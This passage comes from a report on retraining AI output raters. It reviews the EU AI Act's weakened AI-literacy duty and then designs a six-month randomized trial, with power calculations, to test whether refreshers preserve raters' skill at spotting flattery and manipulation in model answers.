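The European Union's AI Act includes a training duty but sets no interval for retraining. Article 4 originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), weakened this duty. Companies now only have to take measures that support the development of literacy and need not guarantee any individual's level, according to a comparison of the old and new texts by another law firm, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The reason given in the preamble to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that a strict duty would not suit every company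 and would burden smaller ones in particular.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms in *AI literacy* that the Act prescribes no standard training and requires no certificate. It advises companies to keep records and to offer refreshers when, for example, their AI systems or how they use them change. The proposed session for each new model version fits the advice on refreshers.

Much of the work of raters and red-teamers may fall outside the Act. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Separate obligations for many high-risk systems do not start until 2027 or 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. A developer therefore cannot take a retraining schedule from Article 4 and has to justify its own by results.

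### A trial inside a rating operation

A company with a few hundred raters could test the schedule in six months without interrupting its work. It would give all new raters the same initial course, then randomly assign them to one of three groups. The first would have no refreshers, the second would have practice with explanations on the proposed dates, and the third would receive only a short reminder to watch for flattery and manipulation on the same dates as the second group's practice. Lain and colleagues used a similar design. If raters work in teams that share tips, the company should assign whole teams, which would require more raters.

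The main result would be d′ on planted items in the sixth month, reported with c and the scores for each type of fault. None of these items should have appeared in a refresher, and nobody should get feedback on them. Because tests also work as practice, half of each group should see no planted items until that last month. Comparing the two halves would show how much the monitoring itself had preserved the skill.

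Hit rates can be used to make a rough estimate of how many raters are needed. Assume that each rater judges 100 planted faults in the final month, and that raters' true hit rates average about 75% with a standard deviation of ten points. Detecting a five-point difference between two groups, with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, then takes about 75 raters per group. If a quarter of the raters leave, the company needs to start with 100 per group, or 300 across the three groups. Detecting a ten-point difference would take only 26 per group at the start. The d′ comparison would need more raters, and a pilot could establish how many more.

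Raters who leave could distort the result, as dropouts may have done in the CPR trial. The company should hold refreshers during paid hours, report how many raters left each group and, where possible, test those raters before they go. It should also promise not to use the trial's scores to decide pay or dismissal, since raters who feared for their jobs would have a reason to search for the planted items.

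A new model will probably arrive during the six months. The company should then test raters on answers from both the old and new models, to distinguish a decline in the raters' skills from training that has become outdated.

The company could also use the group without refreshers to estimate the missing decay rate. Comparing that group's monthly scores with those of similar people who never took the course would show how much of the gain remained at each date. The company could then replace the assumed 60-day half-life in the cost formula with the measured rate. If the reminders worked as well as the practice sessions, it could keep the reminders and drop the sessions.
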